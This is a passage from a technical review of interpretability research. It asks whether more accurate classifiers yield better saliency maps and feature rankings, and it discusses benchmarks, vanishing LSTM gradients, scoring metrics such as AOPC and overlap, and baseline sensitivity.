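Experiments with planted signals provide the ground truth that the study of tables lacks. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated series with 50 features at 50 time steps, or 2,500 values per example. In most of their designs, they added 1 to every value in a chosen region for positive examples and subtracted 1 for negative ones. The rest was background. They combined ten designs with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets.

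The comparison covered four networks: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries a summary forward. Input-cell attention lets it also use earlier inputs directly at every step. A TCN slides its filters along the time axis. The main results cover only models with accuracy above 95%.

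Ismail and colleagues scored each saliency map by weighted precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the top-ranked values' total saliency that falls on informative values. Recall is the fraction of the informative values' total saliency that falls on top-ranked values. Suppose the top-ranked values include informative ones with a total saliency of 6 and background ones with a total of 2, and the remaining informative values total 1.5. Precision is then 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/7.5, or 0.8. The researchers repeated this at a series of cut-offs and took the area under each resulting curve.

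The choice of network had the largest effect on precision and recall, and no attribution method was clearly better than the others. For the LSTM, removing the top-ranked values lowered accuracy about as fast as removing values in a random order, whichever method produced the ranking.

The 2020 paper shows the results for each network only as plots, but *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) gives numbers for the same four types of network on ten datasets from the benchmark. The table shows average test accuracy and how far precision and recall were above or below those of a random ranking.

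| Network | Accuracy | Gradient: precision | Gradient: recall | Integrated gradients: precision | Integrated gradients: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8% | −0.113 | −0.017 | −0.083 | +0.062 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 99.5% | +0.060 | +0.075 | +0.188 | +0.185 |
| TCN | 99.9% | +0.106 | +0.125 | +0.233 | +0.191 |
| Transformer | 99.6% | −0.054 | +0.102 | +0.061 | +0.182 |

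Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between these four networks. The LSTM had the worst gradients, yet it was more accurate than two of the others by a fraction of a percentage point.

A correct attribution map can have low recall. In one of the datasets, 900 of the 2,500 values are informative, but a network may need only a few of them, in which case a correct map would leave out the rest. Low precision is stronger evidence of a faulty attribution, because the background is independent noise that can't help the network predict the label.

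### Why recurrence can hide early inputs

The LSTM's precision was sometimes far below that of a random ranking, which suggests a consistent bias. It was 0.280 below random on a dataset whose signal lies in the middle of the series. We would expect this if the gradient were largest at the last few steps, where that dataset contains only noise.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already explained why this could happen. An early input $x_t$ can affect the final score $S_c$ only through the network's summary $h$ at every later step, up to the last step $T$. Its gradient is therefore a product with one factor per step:

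$$\nabla_{x_t} S_c = \nabla_{h_T} S_c \; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; K_t$$

Here $J_i$ is the rate at which the summary at step $i$ changes with the summary one step earlier, and $K_t$ is the rate at which the summary at step $t$ changes with the input $x_t$. If every $J_i$ is 0.9, an input from 10 steps before the end keeps about 35% of its gradient, and one from 50 steps before keeps about 0.5%. In an LSTM, each $J_i$ depends largely on the forget gate, which controls how much of the old summary is kept at each step. The gates were designed to preserve information for prediction, but Ismail and colleagues found that they didn't preserve enough of the gradient for a useful saliency map. Input-cell attention gives early inputs a more direct path to the output, so their gradients don't have to pass through every step.

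One of the 2019 experiments makes it unlikely that the rankings differ because the LSTM really ignored early inputs. The series had 100 steps, with the signal between steps 30 and 70 and noise elsewhere. The LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy, so it must have used the signal. Yet its saliency map had an overlap score of 0.000 with the informative region, compared with 0.124 for the LSTM with input-cell attention. The overlap score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their order, so it exaggerates the problem for any network with small gradients.

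An experiment with brain scans is better evidence, because it tests what the LSTM relied on. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify which task a person was performing in a scanner. Each recording began with the task and ended with a rest period. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, so that period contained no useful information. Even so, more than 70% of the LSTM's top-ranked features came from it.

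The researchers then tested the ordinary LSTM with features removed. Its accuracy fell by 2% when they removed the 10% of features that its own saliency map ranked highest, and by 6% when they removed the features that ranked highest for the LSTM with input-cell attention. The other network's map was therefore a better guide to what the ordinary LSTM relied on. This is strong evidence that the ordinary LSTM's own map failed to identify those features correctly, although some of the drop could come from testing the network on unusual inputs.

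As with max-pooling, the gradient may still be correct for tiny changes. If the LSTM's prediction has stabilized by step 70, slightly changing an earlier value may have almost no effect, even though replacing the whole signal would change the prediction.

### What later benchmarks report

The 2021 paper also tested a training method that hides the features with the smallest gradients and penalises the network if its output changes. With plain gradients, this raised the TCN's precision advantage over random from 0.106 to 0.168, while test accuracy stayed at 99% to 100%. The ordinary LSTM's advantage fell slightly, from −0.113 to −0.119. With integrated gradients, the LSTM improved from −0.083 to −0.024, still no better than random.

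In the 2020 benchmark, saliency maps often highlighted the right time steps but almost every feature within them. Temporal saliency rescaling, a fix proposed in the same paper, blanks out one time step at a time and measures how much the saliency map changes. It then does the same for individual features and multiplies the two results. For plain gradients on a TCN, this raised precision from 0.328 to 0.381 on one dataset and from 0.229 to 0.326 on another. The network did not change, so some of the original error came from the attribution method.

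Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, tested this rescaling fix and other methods on 120 synthetic datasets, using convolutional networks and LSTMs with accuracy above 90%. The explanations matched the informative values less closely when a series had several features per time step than when it had one. This fits the 2020 finding that maps are poor at separating the features within a time step. Rescaling gave no consistent benefit, and the methods without it were slightly better at ranking informative values near the top.

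Höllig and colleagues averaged these results over the two types of network, so they don't show whether the LSTMs again had the worse maps. Because both benchmarks excluded inaccurate models, they can't show whether saliency maps improve as a poor model becomes a good one.

### Chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three convolutional networks, pretrained on ImageNet, that classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the final layer of each network for ten passes through the X-rays, then fine-tuned the whole network for ten more.

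The agreement scores compare a network's heat map for an image after the eighth pass with the same network's heat map for that image after the nineteenth. They do not compare one network with another, or a heat map with a radiologist's judgement. The overlap score is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one of them highlights. If each map highlights 40% of the image and their overlap covers 30%, the score is 30/50, or 0.6. The scores include only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both points.

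Elangovan and Ting used two variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight based on higher-order derivatives, while LayerCAM weights every position in the map by its own gradient. The table also includes the correlation between the early and late maps, and the accuracy and AUROC after fine-tuning.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
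|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 93.6% | 0.995 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 97.3% | 0.998 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 0.998 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone making a claim about stability has to name the attribution method. The ranking also depends on the measure, since ResNet50V2 is the most stable by correlation under both methods but has the lowest overlap.

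The reversal is smaller than it looks, because the model with the higher overlap changes between methods only for pneumonia. Under both methods, DenseNet201 has the higher overlap for normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 does for tuberculosis and lung opacity. The averages also give tuberculosis 53% of the weight, although it makes up 4.2% of the test images. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019.

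Fine-tuning raised InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.767 to 0.965, but raised DenseNet201's only from 0.935 to 0.941. DenseNet201 may have been more consistent partly because it changed less. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that its dense connections between layers make its explanations more stable.

When LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are applied to the same network at the same point in training, differences between their maps can't come from differences in the model. But the study doesn't establish that either method failed, because the two methods measure slightly different things and the researchers didn't cover the highlighted regions to see whether the predictions changed. The study also doesn't establish that the three networks rely on different parts of an X-ray, because the researchers never compared the networks' maps with each other.

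## Studies in which accuracy and explanation quality rise together

Most of the comparisons so far were between classifiers that already predicted well. Studies that include weaker classifiers, or that follow one network through training, more often find that explanations improve with accuracy. Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Studying and exploiting the relationship between model accuracy and explanation quality*, and every correlation they report between the two is positive.

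### Seven networks and four attribution methods

Jia and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks on two sets of photographs. One has 11,788 pictures of birds in 200 categories, with a box drawn around the bird in each picture. The other has 534 pictures, and the task is to decide whether a picture contains kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand. Experts marked the pixels that belong to the trees.

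They scored each attribution map by its AUROC, with the marked pixels as positives and all others as negatives. The score is the probability that a random marked pixel has a higher attribution than a random unmarked one. For example, if two tree pixels have attributions of 0.9 and 0.4, and two background pixels have 0.5 and 0.1, the tree pixel has the higher attribution in three of the four tree-background pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

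Precision and recall depend heavily on the cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted. For one map, raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 changed precision from 0.29 to 0.66 and recall from 0.48 to 0.11. The map's AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, is 0.64.

The four attribution methods were saliency maps; a backpropagation method, apparently guided backpropagation; Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM; and GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to estimate Shapley values. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and explanation quality across the networks. The rows without AlexNet are recalculated from the other six networks' scores.

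| Dataset | Networks | Guided Grad-CAM | Saliency map | GradientSHAP | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | All seven | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Birds | Without AlexNet | −0.03 | 0.13 | −0.52 | 0.15 |
| Kahikatea | All seven | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Kahikatea | Without AlexNet | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On the bird pictures, the trend depends almost entirely on AlexNet, which had 49.5% accuracy and mostly poor maps. The other six networks, with accuracies between 61.4% and 76.5%, show no consistent positive trend. The kahikatea trend holds even without AlexNet.

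With only seven networks, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to pass the usual significance test, and just one of the eight does. The four columns also share the same networks, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Jia and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy alone. Inception-V3 was the most accurate network on the birds, but ResNet-50 had better maps with all four methods. The mismatch was larger for VGG-11, which was ten percentage points more accurate than SqueezeNet. Its Guided Grad-CAM maps scored 0.526, barely better than chance, while SqueezeNet's scored 0.678. On the kahikatea pictures, choosing by accuracy would have worked well, because DenseNet was the most accurate network and had the best maps with three of the four methods.

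They also measured both quantities after each of 50 passes through the training data. All 28 combinations of network and attribution method had a positive correlation on both datasets. The median correlation was 0.84 for the birds and 0.51 for the kahikatea pictures.

### Using explanations to choose a model

Jia and colleagues proposed choosing a model by a weighted average of its accuracy and its explanation quality:

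$$\text{score}(f) = \alpha\,\text{accuracy}(f) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{explanation quality}(f)$$

Accuracy and explanation quality are both measured on validation examples, which are held out for choosing a model. When there are few of these examples, accuracy is a noisy guide to how a model will do on new data. A model whose maps highlight the tree may then be a safer choice than an equally accurate one whose maps highlight the sky.

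An experiment on the kahikatea data selected models by accuracy, explanation quality or both, with $\alpha$ setting the weight on accuracy. It used only 20% of the pictures for training, 10% for validation and 70% for the final test. The candidates were the versions of each of seven networks at 50 stages of training. Averaged over the seven networks, the selected models had 82.6% test accuracy when accuracy was the only criterion ($\alpha = 1$), 82.9% with $\alpha = 0.7$, and 80.7% when explanation quality was the only criterion ($\alpha = 0$).

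The gain is small, and much of it may come from breaking ties. With about 53 validation pictures, each picture changes accuracy by nearly two percentage points, so many of the 50 candidates probably tied. Average test accuracy was already 82.8% with $\alpha = 0.9$, a setting at which explanation quality can do little more than break ties. Still, the maps evidently contained some information about test accuracy that the validation labels didn't.

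### Ninety models scored in four ways

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of accuracy, from about 10% to 80%. For each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes, the study used ten training stages each of VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t (a small ConvNeXt), which gave 90 models.

They explained each model with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT. CRAFT looks for "concepts", patterns that recur in a network's internal activity, and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. The table summarises what happened as accuracy rose.

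| Category | What it measures | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether removing important features or concepts changes the predictions | No consistent trend | Improved in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t on two of three measures, but not in VGG16 |
| Correctness | Whether the explanation changes when the weights are randomised | No trend, with scores close to zero | Worsened in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t; no clear trend in VGG16 |
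| Sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly (lower is better) | Worsened, especially in VGG16 and ResNet50 | Worsened in ConvNeXt-t only |
| Simplicity | How few features or concepts the explanation uses | Improved in VGG16 and, to a lesser degree, ResNet50 | Almost no change |

Faithfulness improved for CRAFT and simplicity improved for Grad-CAM, each in two of the three architectures, while sensitivity and CRAFT's correctness got worse. The paper's abstract and introduction describe some of these trends differently. For example, the abstract reports that sensitivity fell during training in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t, but the detailed results show that it rose.

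Higher accuracy could by itself produce part of the gain in faithfulness. One of the two measures that improved is how much accuracy a model loses when it is retrained without the important concepts, and a model with 10% accuracy can't lose much. But VGG16 also became more accurate without a significant gain in faithfulness, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The changes in simplicity and sensitivity are harder to judge as better or worse, because a compact map can highlight the wrong part of the input and a more sensitive explanation may just reflect a less stable network.

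### Planted features followed through training

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. The birds' appearance no longer predicted the label, so a network with accuracy well above 50% had to be using the alteration.

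They measured the share of a map's total attribution that fell in the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. For a nearly perfect network, the share should be close to 1. It should also rise during training, as the network comes to rely on the alteration.

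Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration, and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% test accuracy. For these accurate networks, none of the five attribution methods consistently assigned nearly all of its attribution to the altered region. SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, did best, assigning an average of 69% to the region when it covered 40% of the image.

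The share of attribution that SHAP assigned to the watermark rose fairly steadily with accuracy during training. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was mostly mild or noisy. The networks had to rely more on the alteration to become more accurate, so the weak trends were probably caused by flaws in the attribution methods.

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) also found that whether explanations improve with accuracy depends on the explanation method. They trained networks to detect groups of atoms in molecules, such as a benzene ring, and varied the networks' accuracy by shuffling the labels of anywhere from none to all of the training examples. In the benzene task, the accuracy of attributions from class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, closely followed the network's performance,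 but the accuracy of attributions from multiplying the gradient by the input did not.

### More stable rankings

Feature rankings also tend to be more stable when models are more accurate. Liu and Udell (2020) used 25 real datasets in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* and lowered accuracy by training on smaller and smaller parts of the data. At each size they drew 200 random samples, trained models on each, and compared the resulting feature rankings. More accurate models had more similar rankings and more often agreed on the top three features.

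Liu and Udell reasonably treat agreement on the top three as an upper limit on how often a ranking can be right, but rankings could be right far less often, since models can agree on a wrong one. Smaller samples also vary more, which makes both predictions and rankings less reliable. The experiment is therefore better evidence for collecting more data than for choosing the most accurate of several models trained on the same data.

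*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a forecasting LSTM. In seven of ten training runs, the stage chosen for stable explanations also had the lowest loss. But LSTM saliency maps can consistently miss early inputs, so a stable map could still be wrong.

### Why accurate models can hide the trend

These results are compatible with finding no correlation among the 327 DNA networks, all of which had an AUROC above 0.97. A network that performs at chance has usually learned little about which features matter, so its ranking is close to arbitrary. As it learns the task, it has to respond to informative features, and its ranking tends to improve. Once several networks have learned the task, the remaining differences between their rankings may come mostly from other factors, such as the activation function or pooling type.

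Here are eight made-up networks on a task where chance is 50%:

| Network | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Explanation score | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The correlation is 0.95 across all eight networks, but zero among the four most accurate. Choosing by accuracy would avoid the poor rankings of A to D, but it would also select H, although F has the better ranking.

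The correlation can shrink this way even if the underlying relationship is the same at every level of accuracy. Suppose explanation quality rises by $b$ for each point of accuracy and also varies for unrelated reasons, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the standard deviation of accuracy among the models is $s$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{bs}{\sqrt{b^2s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

If the correlation $r$ between accuracy and explanation quality is 0.8 when accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, it drops to about 0.09 when the standard deviation is one point. A study of a few dozen very accurate networks could easily miss a correlation that small.

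The molecule experiments fit this account. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that attributions from untrained networks were no better than random, but attribution accuracy still varied among the best tenth of their trained models, which all had predictive performance above 95%. The bird results from Waikato also fit, because the trend disappears when the weakest network is excluded.

The kahikatea results are an exception, because accuracy and explanation quality still had a correlation of about 0.7 even though all seven networks were between 92.6% and 98.1% accurate. On the 108 test pictures, the least accurate network made eight errors and the most accurate made two. The correlation may be due to chance, or accuracy may be informative within a narrow range on some tasks.

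### When the trend reverses

Explanation quality can also rise with accuracy up to a point and then fall. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the saliency maps of 84 ImageNet networks with maps of the regions that people considered important for recognising each object. They measured agreement by rank correlation, as a percentage of how well people's maps agreed with each other. Agreement peaked at 38% for DenseNet121 and was lower in more accurate networks. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

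Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found a similar reversal in a larger collection of networks. Agreement with people rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet, then fell. The trend was positive among older networks and negative among recent ones, so a study limited to either group would have missed the reversal.

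Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks rely on features that people don't use, such as background textures. Noisier gradients could also contribute, since plain gradients had low faithfulness scores on ConvNeXt in earlier comparisons. But Linsley and colleagues still found the decline with smoothed gradients, so noise is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Accuracy and agreement with people can rise together. Fel and colleagues trained four architectures to match people's maps of important image features as well as the labels. These networks were more accurate and agreed better with people than the same architectures trained normally.

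### Stages of training and different architectures

Studies that follow one network through training hold its architecture fixed. The network starts with random weights, so its accuracy and attribution maps usually both have room to improve. Two curves that rise and then level off will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. Successive stages of training are also very similar, so 50 of them provide much less evidence than 50 separately trained networks would.

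A high correlation between accuracy and map quality during training therefore isn't a reason to expect that a more accurate architecture will have better maps. On the bird pictures, VGG-11's accuracy and the quality of its Guided Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.88 during training, yet VGG-11 finished with much worse maps than the less accurate SqueezeNet.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that attribution accuracy declined late in training, even when the networks weren't overfitting. They reported this as an anecdote and didn't investigate it.

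### Overlap with an object and faithfulness to the model

The Waikato score, like any comparison with hand-marked objects, can penalise a map for correctly showing that a network used the background. As Zhou and colleagues argue, agreement with human judgement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

The Waikato correlations could mean that more accurate networks rely more on the object, that their maps are more faithful, or both. The difference matters mainly to someone testing an attribution method.

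Two ways of scoring explanations can disagree even within one dataset. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used artificial time series with known informative regions. Explanations for class 1 scored higher on overlap with those regions in seven of eight datasets, while explanations for class 0 scored higher in six of eight on a measure based on changing the highlighted values.

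A low overlap score can also point to a problem with the model. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), networks trained on artificial rules about molecules had nearly perfect AUROCs, but some of their attributions missed the atoms named in the rules. The researchers used the misplaced attributions to find small changes to molecules that made the networks misclassify them. One altered molecule still satisfied the rule, but the network gave it a score of 0.018, confidently predicting that it did not. The network had learned something other than the intended rule, and the test set had not revealed this.

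### What accuracy can rule out

Low accuracy is usually a good reason to reject a ranker, because a classifier that has learned little about the labels has little basis for ranking the features. The SVM that ranked Madelon's features well despite near-chance accuracy seems to be an exception, but its accuracy may have understated how much it had learned if its threshold was badly placed.

Among classifiers that all predict well, an accuracy lead of one or two percentage points is weak evidence of a better feature ranking. The kahikatea networks are a reason to give it some weight, but the bird networks and the 327 DNA networks show why it shouldn't be relied on.

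## How to choose classifiers for attribution and feature ranking

The attribution method that works best on one classifier may do poorly on another. Møller and colleagues scored nine attribution methods on four ImageNet networks. The table gives the faithfulness scores of RISE, integrated gradients and their own method, Ra-NEM. Ra-NEM trains a second network to predict rankings that do well on insertion and deletion curves.

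| Classifier | RISE | Integrated gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.568 | 0.397 | 0.607 |
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.395 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.468 |
| ViT | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.506 |
| Average | 0.422 | 0.374 | 0.494 |

RISE beats integrated gradients easily on the two older convolutional networks but loses on the other two. RISE has the higher average score, which hides those two losses. Ra-NEM has the highest score of all nine methods on three networks but ranks fifth on VGG16, so a study that left out VGG16 would have found it best on every network tested.

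Møller and colleagues suspect that RISE's smooth maps suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but not networks that process images in patches. They didn't test this, and the ConvNeXt result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. For the scores in the table, they used zeros for the deletion curve and a blurred image for the insertion curve. When they used the same replacement for both curves, RISE beat integrated gradients on ConvNeXt, whether the replacement was zeros, blurring or noise. The ViT result looks more solid, because RISE's large lead on ResNet50 also disappeared on a ViT in the scores from Muzellec and colleagues.

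How well a classifier is trained can also affect how attribution methods rank. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on each of three image datasets, stopping one of each pair after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the network trained longer reached 83.9% accuracy and the other reached 56.9%. They then ranked attribution methods by sensitivity, which measures how much an attribution map changes between an image and similar training images. Integrated gradients came last on the more accurate CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the less accurate one. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third on the more accurate network to last on the less accurate one.

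Kiourti and colleagues blame the metric, which treats images as similar if their pixels are close, even when the network responds to them very differently. Their own metric also requires similar outputs, and it ranked the methods' sensitivity in the same order for both networks in each pair. But with one pair per dataset, we can't tell how much the order would vary between two equally accurate networks. A consistent order can also be wrong. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method, yet it did worst at predicting how the output changes when features are missing.

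### Why scores from different classifiers may not be comparable

These results are a reason to test on several classifiers, but they don't show that a higher score on one classifier than on another means better explanations.

One problem is that the ranking of attribution methods can depend on the value that replaces a missing feature. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 methods on a single ResNet50 and varied only the replacement. The ranking by deletion score changed a great deal. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. If zeros replace the missing features, integrated gradients, RISE, occlusion and gradient times input give the best possible deletion score. If the test adds uniform random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the best score.

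Suppose a linear model has weights of 3 and 1, and an input has the values 0.2 and 1. Setting the first feature to zero changes the output by 0.6, and setting the second to zero changes it by 1, so the second looks more important. If we instead add 0.5, the average of noise between 0 and 1, to each feature in turn, the output changes by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first looks more important.

The order by insertion score was much more stable, but about 80% of that score came from steps where the images were very unlike the network's training data. The stability may therefore reflect how the network handles such images.

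Replacing the same pixels with the same grey is not the same test for two classifiers, because a patch that looks empty to a person can still carry information for a network. Picard and colleagues found that a network confidently predicted some class for most of their replacement images, even with nothing left of the original picture. They then searched for an image that reduced the activity in a network's second-to-last layer to zero, and these "neutral" images looked very different for different networks.

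The classifier's own structure also limits its scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). This is the average drop in a model's output as an experimenter removes its $N$ features one at a time:

$$\text{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-r_{1:i}})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the order of removal and $x_{-r_{1:i}}$ is the input without the first $i$ features in that order. If the most important features are removed first, a good ranking has a high AOPC. Edin and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible AOPC for four simple models, each of which outputs 1 when all four features are present.

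| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.650 | 0.925 |

A perfect ranking scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.9 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one feature. In the last two rows, even the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

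Their solution is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

A perfect ranking then scores 1 for every model. The limits also differ in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was typically around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be very good for the first but mediocre for the second.

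Edin and colleagues compared the raw and normalised scores of 12 language models and eight attribution methods. Normalising often changed the order of the models but rarely the order of the methods within a model. On a set of news articles, the rank correlation between the raw and normalised orders was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Someone who only wants to compare methods on one classifier can usually skip normalising.

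Normalising also takes a lot of computation. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, and 12 features can be removed in about 479 million orders. A faster approximate search needs about $BN^2$ runs of the model for $N$ features, where $B$ is the number of partial orders kept at each step. With $B = 5$, an image divided into 196 patches would need about 190,000 runs. Some datasets need a much larger $B$, such as 1,000 for the news articles. Normalising doesn't solve the replacement problem either, because the limits also depend on the replacement value.

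Scores for overlap with a marked region have a different problem, because some overlap happens by chance. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied two networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. This is regression, but the scoring problem is the same for classifiers. They scored random maps against experts' outlines of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The average overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the picture. An overlap of 0.5 would therefore be about three times chance for adults and four times for children.

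Even after correction for chance, the overlap scores greatly understated how differently the two networks depended on the ventricle, although they ranked the networks in the right order. The networks' maps had overlaps of 3.55 and 4.20 times chance, a difference of 18%. Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, and did the same to a control region of equal size. Replacing the ventricle moved the prediction six times as much as replacing the control region in the network with the higher overlap, but only twice as much in the other network.

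Han and Kim used a different attribution method for each network, so the overlap gap may come partly from the methods. Raw overlap also ranged from 0.465 to 0.520 across three copies of one network that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy would have been a good guide in this study, because the more accurate network also depended more on the ventricle.

### Design choices that change attribution quality

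Some of these problems go away if a score uses only the order of the features. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each image into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time and recorded how far the logit fell. Their score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch, so a network gets no advantage from being more confident.

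To make images with a missing patch familiar, they first fine-tuned every network on a mixture of intact images and images with one random patch blanked out. This took about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. They then compared networks of different designs on ImageNet:

| Change in design | Attribution quality | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
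| ResNet from 18 to 152 layers | Fell | 70.6 → 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 to a wider version | Fell for most methods | 76.9 → 78.5 |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | Fell | 76.9 → 82.7 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Rose | 76.9 → 72.1 |
| Batch normalisation removed from ResNet-50 | Rose | 76.9 → 75.1 |
| Bias terms (added constants) removed as well | Rose for almost all methods | 75.1 → 73.3 |

In every row, accuracy and attribution quality moved in opposite directions. Hesse and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade-off. But their comparison covers few designs, and many of the changes that raise accuracy also make the network larger or more complicated. The added complexity could be lowering attribution quality, in which case choosing a less accurate network of the same design wouldn't help.

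The score also favours networks that treat patches separately. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small patches, scored 0.797, while the best attribution method on ResNet-50 scored 0.255. Blanking out patches one at a time can't fully show what a network does if it combines information from several patches.

Hesse and colleagues report that the ranking of attribution methods stayed fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which is some evidence against the idea that each classifier needs its own method. But changing how the methods are scored can reverse their ranking even on one classifier. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored higher than RISE (0.196 to 0.131) when the researchers blanked out single patches, but lower (0.162 to 0.480) when they deleted more and more of the image.

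They also found that attributions were better when computed from logits than from probabilities. Their score measures falls in the logit, which makes this result less surprising. Using logits doesn't remove the risk that a shift shared by every logit distorts the gradients.

A single component of a classifier can determine whether an attribution method works. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, scored attribution maps by localisation on 2 × 2 grids of pictures, as Gairola and colleagues did. Blurring the gradient-times-input maps improved localisation a great deal on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. One difference is that ResNet18 uses batch normalisation. When Rao and colleagues tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring did not consistently improve localisation.

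They suggest that batch normalisation, which centres values around zero, makes the sign of each contribution nearly random. Blurred integrated gradients improved for both VGG11 and ResNet18, so the problem is specific to one combination of method and network. A researcher who tested only the original VGG11 would have recommended a fix that fails on networks with batch normalisation.

### Explaining a deployed model

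Someone who needs to explain a model already in use should keep that model, even if another has cleaner gradients. They can change the attribution method instead and test it on the deployed model.

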